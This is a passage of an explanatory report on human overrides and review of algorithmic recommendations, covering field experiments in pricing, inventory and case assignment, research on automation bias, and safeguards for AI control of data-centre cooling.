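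The experiment ran for eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. Each salesperson first entered her own price, and the system then chose at random whether to email her the copy's recommended price or only ask her to confirm or edit her own. The second email was included because a second look might improve a price even without a recommendation. Average profit per item was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it. Profit rose because customers accepted more quotes, while margins on accepted quotes hardly changed.

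The gain was large for so few visible changes. Salespeople moved their price in the recommended direction on 19% of items, but they also did so on 14% of items in the comparison group, where they couldn't see the recommendation. If the whole gain came from the extra 5% of items, each of those changes would have earned about $200, twice the normal profit on an item. The recommendation may also have improved changes that salespeople would have made anyway. The test covered only eight days at one company, so it supports the claim that consistency helps more strongly than it supports the 11% estimate.

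The salespeople also charged lower margins the day after customers accepted many quotes, although yesterday's sales should not affect what today's customer will pay. The recommendations removed most of this effect.

Some of the salespeople's disagreements with the recommended prices looked well founded. When salespeople saw a recommendation and moved their price the opposite way, customers accepted more than half of the quotes, compared with 26% to 43% for similar changes in the comparison group. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer compare these disagreements to the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken-leg" cases. A model may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can do better. Similarly, a salesperson may hear on the phone that a customer needs the metal tomorrow. The researchers call this explanation speculative because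 the salespeople chose when to disagree.

### Price cuts at Zalando

The fashion retailer Zalando has tested overrides on a much larger scale. Every week, its pricing program sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, and the discount takes effect unless a category manager changes it. These managers know their part of the fashion market well and can spot a trend before it appears in sales data. However, their overrides can only lower a price, and each override applies the same discount in every country. If a boot sells well in Sweden and badly in Italy, a 40% discount meant for Italy also lowers the price in Sweden, where Zalando could have charged more.

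Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices, and those products brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Another group of managers must approve the changes, but they check only whether the overall discount level suits their country. They accept or reject products in batches that can contain thousands. The category managers therefore have most of the real authority over individual price cuts.

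Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe two experiments in which Zalando blocked overrides for a random selection of products. The company first tried this only on overrides that it expected to do badly. It ranked every override by the difference in profit margin that its own forecasts predicted between the program's price and the manager's, and used the bottom half. It then ran a larger experiment that blocked overrides regardless of rank. These are the effects on products for which managers had proposed a change:

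| | Blocking low-ranked overrides | Blocking all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% is less dramatic than it looks because some of these products would have lost money at the managers' prices, so the percentage is calculated from a small base. The contrast between the two columns is more informative. Huelden and colleagues divided the overrides in the larger experiment by rank and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half appeared to increase profit, though that result was not statistically significant. The effects of good and bad overrides had roughly cancelled out, and the company could tell the two apart beforehand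 with a measure it already used for other purposes.

A manager's price can look better than the program's, even by the program's own forecasts, because the program works under safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change. These limits keep it from acting on doubtful forecasts, but a manager's override can exceed them. Huelden and colleagues believe that the profitable overrides are mostly cases in which the forecasts already pointed to a larger discount and the manager, for her own reasons, wanted one too. In those cases, the forecasts and the manager's judgment separately support a discount that the company wouldn't let the program make alone.

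The experiments lasted only about two weeks. Products that sold 39% fewer units left Zalando with more stock, and the results do not show how much it later earned from that stock or had to write off. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando, although the category managers in the first experiment did not know it was happening and so could not adjust their behaviour.

### Differences between people

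The quality of overrides may also depend on who makes them. The clearest evidence comes from bail decisions, in which judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events, though Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

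For a company, this means that an average over all its planners may hide two or three whose overrides are valuable. These planners are hard to identify because the outcome of the rejected option is never observed. A court never learns how a defendant kept in jail would have behaved if released, and a retailer never learns how a coat would have sold at the price its manager rejected. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to deal with these missing outcomes. A retailer can block some overrides at random, as Zalando did, but it needs many overrides from each planner to separate skill from luck.

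### Allowing fewer overrides

A company can also let its staff choose which recommendations to override but limit how many. A Chinese vending-machine company with more than 59,000 machines tested this, as Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*. Its program sets the quantity of each product to put in a machine. The company randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group could not override the program, another could do so freely, and workers in the third could reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

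Unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95% compared with no overrides, but they also cut sales by 1.19%. Workers with the limit cut stock by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, without harming sales. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a worker with only two overrides saves them for the products she is surest about. The company therefore doesn't need to work out which overrides are good, as Zalando had to, because the limit gives workers a reason to do so themselves. The benefit was largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and for growth-stage products, where the car-parts buyers also did well.

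The experiment tested only one limit, which applied only to reductions. A fixed limit could do harm when many proposals are wrong at the same time. For instance, if the office around a vending machine closes for a month, the worker could still reduce only two of its products. In a simulation, Zhao and colleagues tailored the policy to individual workers, which raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but the company has not tried this in the field.

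Limiting the size of overrides is riskier. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite earlier forecasting research in which large adjustments to a statistical forecast improved it and small ones didn't. This may be because people make large changes when they have new information and small ones when they don't. If so, a rule that let planners change a quantity by up to 10% would allow the unhelpful changes and block the informed ones. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite mixed evidence, including a case in which only small deviations helped, so a company would need to check its own records before setting such a limit.

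### Predicting overrides

Zalando could use its ranking to block any manager's change that the forecasts predict would cause a loss. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer go further and assign each quote before anyone prices it, using a second program they trained to predict whether the salesperson or her copy would earn more. The program sent complicated requests, such as those with many items or metal that needed cutting, to the salesperson and ordinary ones to the copy. This deferral rule raised expected profit 7.8% above that of the salespeople working alone, compared with 4.9% when the copies priced everything. Both figures are estimates from a model of customer demand, because the company would not let the copies set prices by themselves.

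Companies can also predict when workers will override a recommendation and change it beforehand. In Alibaba's warehouses, a program tells packers which box to use and in what order to fill it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. They typically chose a larger box, which the researchers say uses extra packing time and material. The researchers distinguish two reasons for deviating. In an information deviation, the packer has information the program lacks and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit only in one awkward arrangement.

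Sun and colleagues built a program that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, this cut the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and reduced average packing time by 4.5%. The time saving is the more useful result, because fewer box changes would be no benefit if the packers had been right. The spare-parts firm can likewise treat a repeated override as a possible fault in the program. For example, if the planner changes every proposal for one remote site, the program may be using the wrong delivery time.

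### Asking for information instead of a decision

An override combines what a person knows with what she concludes from it. The planner may know that a mine will run its crusher on double shifts next month when this isn't in the program's data. She may be worse at working out how many seals to send, given the stock at thirty-nine other sites. If she enters the extra shifts as a change to the forecast, the program can calculate the number of seals with better information.

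*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a test of this arrangement at a spare-parts retail chain. Merchants could adjust the demand forecasts that an inventory program used to set stock levels. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. This gain is not directly comparable to the 5.77% loss in the car-parts experiment, where merchants rejected removals instead of adjusting forecasts. Nobody has randomly assigned the same merchants to both arrangements.

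Kesavan and colleagues also found that a company doesn't necessarily make more money when its forecasts are more accurate. An error of ten units matters little for a cheap part that the shop can easily store, but it matters a great deal for a high-margin part that customers will buy elsewhere if it is out of stock. A company that rewards planners for forecast accuracy may therefore encourage them to adjust the wrong products.

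Using people's information can also make them more willing to accept the result. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, worked with a drinks vending machine company whose algorithm advised workers on which drinks to stock. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers on average did not follow it, according to an account of the study by HKUST (2023). Workers became more willing to follow the advice when the algorithm included their own sales forecasts.

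Workers who used the advice did so mostly on machines with volatile sales and avoided using it on the busiest machines, where a better choice of drinks would presumably have earned the most. They may have trusted their own judgement on the machines they knew best. Kawaguchi's result mainly concerns acceptance, and workers could in principle accept advice more readily because it included their own mistakes, which made it worse. The profit figures from the spare-parts chain are stronger evidence that the information itself is worth having.

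### Showing managers the results

Zara altered the program's screen twice in the three years after its introduction, to change what managers paid attention to. The first change displayed the revenue measure that the program was designed to maximise, and had no significant effect on how often managers followed its recommendations. The second added a reference point for judging whether a figure was good or bad. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca estimate that, with both changes in place, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. They also report a rise in overall revenue. IESE Insight adds that the effect was strong among the managers who had overridden the program most.

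This remedy suits overrides that come from habit, because it shows managers how the habit hurts their results. It wouldn't help much with inconsistency. After eight days of seeing recommendations, the metals salespeople still did not price more like their copies when they had no recommendation to look at. Feedback that pushes everyone towards the program could also discourage a buyer from acting on something useful a supplier has just said.

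Managers may also judge equally accurate forecasts differently depending on what they think produced them. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from AI than after equally poor forecasts from a traditional model. A company that renames its forecasting software "AI" might therefore get more overrides even if the software's accuracy stays the same.

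### Removing discretion altogether

If most overrides do harm, a company may want to forbid them. Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried something close to this in 2023, with legal analysts' time as the scarce resource. Team leaders had always assigned the cases against polluting firms to analysts. For a randomly chosen group of analysts, a program did this instead, using each case's complexity, its legal deadline and the expected time for each step. The program was designed to maximize the number of cases completed and to spread the work more evenly.

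*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Analysts who received their cases from the program were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time than those who received them from team leaders. The team leaders' analysts finished only about 40% of cases on time, so using the program meant losing roughly one in eight timely completions. Fines and appeals did not differ between the groups, so the team leaders' analysts do not seem to have sacrificed quality to finish more cases on time.

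The team leaders had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. They knew from daily contact who wrote well, who understood a sector's case law and who was reliable under pressure, but the agency's records contained none of this. The program was at a particular disadvantage because the agency had just hired dozens of temporary staff. The program drew up the lists before the agency had recruited 34 of the analysts.

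The agency also tested a milder use of the software, which showed analysts a suggested completion date for some cases. This raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly where team leaders had assigned the cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that the experiment replaced the leaders' judgement and evened out the workload at the same time. They did not test a program whose assignments team leaders could override, which might have done better than either the program or the leaders alone.

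Average results like these also leave out rare and very large errors, which matter more as the stakes rise. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall pricing programs that tracked competitors without supervision and eventually priced a textbook at $23 million. In another case, software priced thousands of products at £0.01, and some small sellers lost up to £100,000. A planner who glanced at such a price would have stopped it, even if her ordinary overrides lost money. A company can keep this protection while restricting routine overrides, for example by holding any price or shipment far outside its usual range until someone checks it.

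### Older programs and newer ones

Many of these results come from software that is simple by current standards. Zara's program dates from 2008, the models that imitated the metals salespeople were linear regressions on quotes from 2016 and 2017, and the Peruvian agency used a standard optimisation method with settings it had chosen itself. The effects may differ in size with newer systems, which can make better use of sparse sales data and leave fewer errors for people to correct.

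Good overrides rely on managers' private information, and this reason for overriding should last longer, because a better method cannot recover a fact missing from its data. The growth-stage advantage that Kesavan and Kushwaha found in 2020 appeared again in the 2026 vending-machine experiment. It could shrink if companies gave their programs access to suppliers' order books or records of sales calls, because that information would no longer be private.

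Scale may restrict overrides more than any policy does. Columbia Business School reports that by late 2025, an AI system at Alibaba was managing stock for more than one million product-warehouse combinations. It shortened the time products spent in storage without causing more shortages. It was trained partly on what experienced managers already expect, such as not placing a large order when stock is high, which AI systems without such guidance sometimes failed to learn. Checking a million decisions at eighteen seconds each would take 5,000 hours. Managers can still use their knowledge to shape such a system's training and forecasts, but they will see only a tiny share of its individual decisions.

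## How well people catch errors when they approve recommendations

A manager who may override a program can choose which proposals to look at, while one who must approve them has to answer every one. The approval rule guarantees only that someone answers, even though it looks like the stronger safeguard. Several features of approval work make careless answers more likely.

### How review weakens

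A good program makes few errors. If 2% of the 400 proposals the planner receives each week are wrong, she has eight errors to find. If she has time to check 24 a week properly and picks them at random, she will find an error about once every two weeks. The other 47 checks in that time only confirm that the program was right, so after a few months checking feels pointless.

In the earlier value-of-review example, four out of five of the careless planner's objections were wrong. If the firm shows her these results, she will probably object less often. Unless she can tell her good objections from her bad ones, she will make fewer of both.

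High volume makes errors harder to catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops involved only four small groups and a staged task, so they are evidence of how such work feels but not of how many errors people miss.

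The reviewer also sees the recommendation before she has formed her own view. Once she has read that a site needs 12 seals, she is more likely to ask whether 12 is unreasonable than to work out how many the site needs, and many wrong numbers seem reasonable. Psychologists call this pull towards a first number anchoring.

Disagreeing is then more work than agreeing. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting usually means finding a better number and typing a reason.

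These pressures all encourage automation bias. Drawing on earlier research, Ji notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) that this bias can persist even when a person holds formal authority.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias takes two forms, which researchers call errors of commission and errors of omission. A planner makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for example by approving the program's proposal to send twelve seals to a site whose repair history shows that it needs two. She makes an error of omission when the program proposes nothing for a site that is about to run out, and she sends nothing because no proposal prompted her to look.

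An approval rule gives a reviewer a chance to catch errors only in the recommendations she sees. If the system leaves out a shipment it should have recommended, that shipment has no row on her screen. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) describes a similar problem at a bank, where an angry customer wrote to support, "You must be proud of what you just did", and a program that sorted messages by mood labelled the message joyful. An employee who reviewed only the messages labelled angry would never have seen it.

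Errors of omission can also stay hidden afterwards. Salgado-Criado points out that a company cannot assess the job candidates it wrongly rejected. The spare-parts firm can learn of an omission when a site runs out of seals and complains. Either organisation can look for omissions by adding to the reviewer's list a random sample of cases that the program left alone. In most of the experiments below, participants saw every case along with the program's answer, so the results are better evidence about following wrong advice than about missing what the program overlooked.

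### Comparing the pair with each alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared results from different tasks using g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

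The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for the studies, selected them and extracted the numbers. The two analyses share almost no experiments but reach similar results:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
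| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but using whichever of the two was better alone would have given even better results. The second figure for 2026 is less reliable than it looks, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Few results included that measurement because most experimenters were testing whether AI helps people. A company with an approval rule needs it to know whether human approval improves on the AI's decisions.

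The answer depends mainly on who is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both, with a g of +0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. Two of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues describe, which came from one research team using the same experimental design, show the difference:

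| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This hypothesis fits both tasks. It is a problem for approval rules because companies tend to adopt a program when it outperforms their staff, and in those cases reviewers made the results worse.

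The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the type of task. The average effect was negative (−0.27) when people had to choose among fixed options, which is what an approver does. It was positive (+0.19) when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, though the difference from zero could be due to chance.

These averages may undervalue a reviewer who knows things the program doesn't. Someone classifying a photograph sees the same picture as the AI, whereas the car-parts buyers in the field experiment could ask manufacturers about orders. The comparison is also demanding, because picking the better performer after seeing both scores gives that performer the benefit of any luck. Still, a company that wants to justify an approval rule by its accuracy should know how well its program and its reviewers each do alone, and few companies measure both.

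### Better programs and less careful reviewers

The delegation models discussed earlier predict that a reviewer will check less when the program is better. Dell'Acqua modeled the same effect for recruiters and tested it in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

In one model, a program gives a recruiter a signal about whether a candidate is good. She can follow the signal or put in the effort to find out for certain, which she does only when the signal leaves her unsure. A more precise program leaves her unsure less often, so she checks fewer candidates, and some of the program's remaining errors get through.

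Suppose half the candidates are good and a check costs the recruiter a tenth of what a correct decision is worth to her. She then skips the check whenever the program makes her at least 90% sure. Dell'Acqua's equations give these results:

| Program alone is right | Recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 80% of candidates | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
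| 94% | 20% | 1.1% |

Improving the program from 75% to 87.5% raises the number of wrong decisions by more than half. Further improvement lowers the number again, to zero with a perfect program. The recruiter is acting reasonably, since the effort she saves matters far more to her than the extra errors do. But an employer who cares about errors and doesn't count her effort is worse off. The model also overstates her accuracy, because it assumes that a check always reveals the truth.

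Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew every candidate's real score. The recruiters were randomly assigned to work with no AI or with a program that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which they had. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each, and the main results come from the other 32.

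Recruiters given a program that was 75% accurate judged candidates more accurately than those given one that was 85% accurate. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They improved on the weaker program's advice, but they did worse than inexperienced colleagues when given a perfect program, because any change they made to its recommendations was a mistake.

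Recruiters given the worse program outperformed those given the better one, but that doesn't show they outperformed the better program alone. A firm that accepted all of the better program's recommendations would be right about 85% of the time without using any of its recruiters' time, so the result is weak grounds for buying worse software. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book that says recruiters with high-quality AI became "less skilled in their own judgment". That overstates the finding, because an hour's work is hardly long enough to show that people lost a skill rather than just paid less attention.

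### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, study what happens when people can ask a chatbot for the answer. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate reasoning. Someone using a calculator, by contrast, hands over one step and stays in charge of the problem.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions adapted from a test where the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They were free to ignore it, but consulted it on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15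 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, access to it would raise their overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would gain 21 percentage points. Surrender can therefore be a sensible habit for someone who wants answers, but it is a poor one for a reviewer, who can improve accuracy only when the program is wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, participants did worse than people who had no AI.

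Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people, but they come from short puzzles, and an experienced planner knows her sites in a way that no participant knew the questions. Participants surrendered more if they trusted AI more, and less if they enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on reasoning ability. A company might therefore find large differences among its own reviewers, as Angelova and colleagues did among judges.

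### Whether a human check makes a bad system acceptable

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green used evidence of this kind to argue against policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In his view, people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they miss the algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. He also argued that the requirement itself does harm, because an agency can answer objections to a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, when it might otherwise have had to fix or drop the algorithm. Green proposed that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both claims to public review.

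The argument also applies to companies. An engineer who objects that the grid program has no data on home ventilators may be told that the operator makes the final decision. The approval step then ends the discussion without reducing the risk, because the operator cannot see the ventilators either.

The best reply is that Green's evidence counts only against oversight that exists in name only. Faas and colleagues draw on work by Sterz and others, who hold that an overseer is effective only if she can intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in a fit state to act, and wants to do the job properly. The grid operator doesn't know enough, and neither does a planner who has eighteen seconds per proposal. On this view, a company should try to meet the missing conditions before it gives up on human review.

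The reply is stronger against the first step of Green's argument than against the second. Meeting the conditions costs money, while a nominal reviewer is cheap and reassures outsiders almost as well, so a company has reason to appoint one and do nothing more. The reply therefore works only if somebody tests whether reviewers catch errors, which is close to what Green asks for. Still, rejecting a flawed program because its reviewers are imperfect may mean going back to something worse, since people with AI did better on average than people alone in both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues.

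### Changing the review

Researchers have studied explanations the most. In the 2024 analysis, neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching gain over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. These results are compatible because an explanation can help by persuading people to follow a program that is usually right, while doing little to help them catch its errors. A planner may get more from seeing the repair history that would prove a proposal wrong than from an explanation of why it is right.

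Having people record their own judgement before they see the recommendation directly addresses anchoring. Designers call this kind of method cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. The metals salespeople in the pricing experiment worked this way, but none saw the recommendation first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered. The method also takes up most of the time the program saves. The planner would need about 33 hours to review 400 proposals at five minutes each.

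The reviewer could decide a random two dozen cases a week without the program. The firm would then learn how accurate she is on her own, which according to the 2024 analysis is the best guide to whether her review helps.

Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that a firm mixes in with real proposals to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of bags. Suppose the firm adds ten wrong proposals a week and, before anything ships, removes any that the planner approved. If she catches 60 of the 100 added over ten weeks, her detection rate, d in the value-of-review formula, is probably between 50% and 70%. The firm can't estimate this rate from real errors, because it doesn't know about the ones she missed. It could also add proposals it has verified as correct, to measure how many good ones she spoils.

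Seeding also raises the share of wrong proposals she sees from 2% to over 4%, which may keep her alert for the same reason the weaker program kept Dell'Acqua's recruiters alert. But the seeds have to resemble the program's real mistakes. If they are absurd, such as an order of 4,000 seals for one pump, she will score well and still miss the order for twelve.

Rotation and workload limits have less direct evidence behind them. Salgado-Criado suggests that the people who make decisions with a program and those who oversee them could alternate roles, so that each understands the other's job, but he bases this on interviews. Shaw and Nave's second experiment offers some evidence on workload. Time pressure changed how well people did overall, but they did worse when the chatbot was wrong whether or not they were under time pressure. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct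 answers and gave them feedback on each question, but the effect remained. More time and better incentives are probably worth having, but a firm shouldn't expect them to make approvers catch errors reliably.

A more promising change is to give the person and the program separate parts of the decision instead of having both make all of it. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, too few to establish a gain. The 2026 analysis includes more such experiments, and dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. This finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the results from the spare-parts chain, where merchants adjusted forecasts and the program set the stock levels.

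### Inspecting the process

Salgado-Criado argues that a person who approves every case is part of the system, not its overseer, and can tire or drift like any other part. Oversight in his sense resembles quality assurance in a factory. The overseer stands outside the process, monitors the combined results of the program and its human approver, and has the authority to change either or shut the program down.

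Such an overseer works mostly with totals and exceptions. Every day, a hotel chain's program may set prices for each room type in each hotel on every future date, which is too many for anyone to check one by one. The overseer sets limits for measures such as revenue and customer satisfaction, and investigates when a result falls outside them. She then corrects the program rather than the single case. One hotel marketing manager found that a program choosing photographs for travel sites picked too many pictures of young women at swimming pools. The pictures sold rooms but didn't suit the brand, so the company adjusted the program.

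Managers told Salgado-Criado that they check many individual cases when a program is new and move to overall figures once it has proved reliable. The danger then shifts from trusting the program too little to trusting it too much.

The spare-parts firm could apply this to its 24 weekly checks. It would choose them at random and investigate the program whenever four weeks of checks found five or more errors. If the true error rate stayed at 2%, the firm would investigate needlessly after about 4% of four-week periods. If the rate rose to 6%, perhaps because a supplier had changed its part numbers, the firm would notice within four weeks about 69% of the time. These figures assume that a five-minute check is always right.

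This kind of inspection controls the error rate but lets most individual errors through. With 24 checks among 400 proposals, the planner sees only 6% of the mistakes before they ship. That is reasonable when a mistake costs €300, but the grid company can't wait four weeks to learn that its program ranks districts badly. It would have to test the program on past and simulated shortages instead. Salgado-Criado's account is also based on interviews with ten managers in Spanish service companies, most of whom run low-risk systems. It describes how they organise oversight but doesn't measure how many failures they catch.

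### Dividing a fixed number of checks

Random checks spread attention evenly, even though the program may be reliable for pumps but erratic for conveyors. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents an algorithm that directs a fixed number of human checks to the tasks that need them most. It estimates an average for each task, such as customers' average answer to a survey question, by using a limited number of human answers to correct cheap AI predictions.

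Each task q has an importance w, a cost per check c, and a difficulty A. Difficulty is the variation in the human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With n checks, the uncertainty about the task's average is A/n, so one more check reduces the weighted uncertainty by about wA/n². The budget is best spent when an extra euro would achieve the same reduction everywhere, which gives

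n proportional to √(wA/c)

When importance and cost are equal, the number of checks should be proportional to the square root of a question's difficulty. In the survey that Ye and colleagues used, the hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, so it should get about three times as many checks.

How hard a program is to check depends partly on how consistent its errors are. If it always forecasts 20 seals too many, the firm can find the pattern with a few checks and subtract 20 from then on. A program that is sometimes 20 too high and sometimes 20 too low needs far more checking, even though its average error may be zero.

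A firm doesn't know in advance how difficult each task is, so the algorithm learns this from human answers. Each answer improves the estimate for its task and shows how closely the AI's answers track people's on that task. The algorithm then assigns the next check to the task where it could plausibly do the most good per euro, estimating that benefit generously for tasks with few checks so far. Saketos and colleagues' deferral rule also uses extra reviews early on, for much the same reason.

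In a simulation with 2,000 checks, the algorithm's expected error was 3.4% higher than that of an ideal allocation made with full knowledge of the difficulties. The expected error of an even split was 36.4% higher than the ideal. The algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than the even split to reach the same accuracy. On real data from a survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people, it needed at most 4.5% fewer answers.

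The spare-parts firm could use the algorithm to find out how far off the program's quantities are for each kind of part, and then decide which kinds a planner should keep reviewing one by one. The firm can't use it to decide whether to approve a particular shipment. The gain depends on how much the tasks differ in importance, cost of checking and difficulty of prediction. When Ye and colleagues made all three vary widely, the algorithm cut the error by up to 40% compared with dividing the checks equally. A firm whose parts are about the same in all three respects can divide its checks equally.

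## Automatic control of plants and grids under human supervision

A planner can read a proposed shipment before it leaves, but the equipment in a cooling plant, refinery or power grid often has to respond to constantly changing conditions before anyone could read a proposal. A program that chooses twelve settings every five minutes makes 288 sets of choices a day. If an operator took five minutes to approve each set, the approvals would take 24 hours.

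Companies therefore put people on the loop. People choose the goal and preset the operating limits within which an automatic controller may act without approval. A separate safety system can stop the controller, and control then passes to an operator or a simpler controller.

### The layers of a control system

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Much of it has run automatically since long before AI. In the most common method, PID control, a controller adjusts a valve or motor according to how far a measurement is from its target, how much error has built up and how fast the error is changing. A person or another program has to choose the target, which engineers call a setpoint.

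Engineers often describe a control system as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this model to show where AI fits. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, wrote this voluntary guidance with seven other agencies.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
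|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate one process or line | Spotting anomalies, balancing load, keeping equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens and systems for overseeing one process | Detecting early signs of faults and alerting operators |
| 3 | Systems that manage and record the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
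| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning work, analysing plant data, detecting cyberattacks |

At levels 0 to 3, companies typically use predictive models that learn from plant data. They typically use large language models only at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

In most of these examples, AI informs a person, who then acts. Some companies have instead let a program choose setpoints or valve positions. Google ran such a program in the cloud and sent its instructions to each data centre, while a Japanese chemical plant connected one directly to its level 2 control system. Where the program runs affects security. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the plant without giving AI systems lasting access to the plant, which suits a program that only advises. A program that controls equipment from the cloud needs a channel back in, which an attacker could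 exploit or a network fault could cut.

### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind claimed that the program reduced the cooling bill by 40%.

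Two years later, Google let the program act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) traces the idea partly to the operators who had been approving the program's recommendations. They had learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

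Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the program chose the combination that should use the least energy within its safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which cover different moments:

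| When | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The program discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence; the program and the local control system each check the rest against their own limits |
| During operation | Software monitors the limits continuously; the cloud and the data centre stay in constant contact |
| After a violation or fault | The plant switches automatically to a neutral state; the switch is gradual; ordinary control rules take over if AI control ends |
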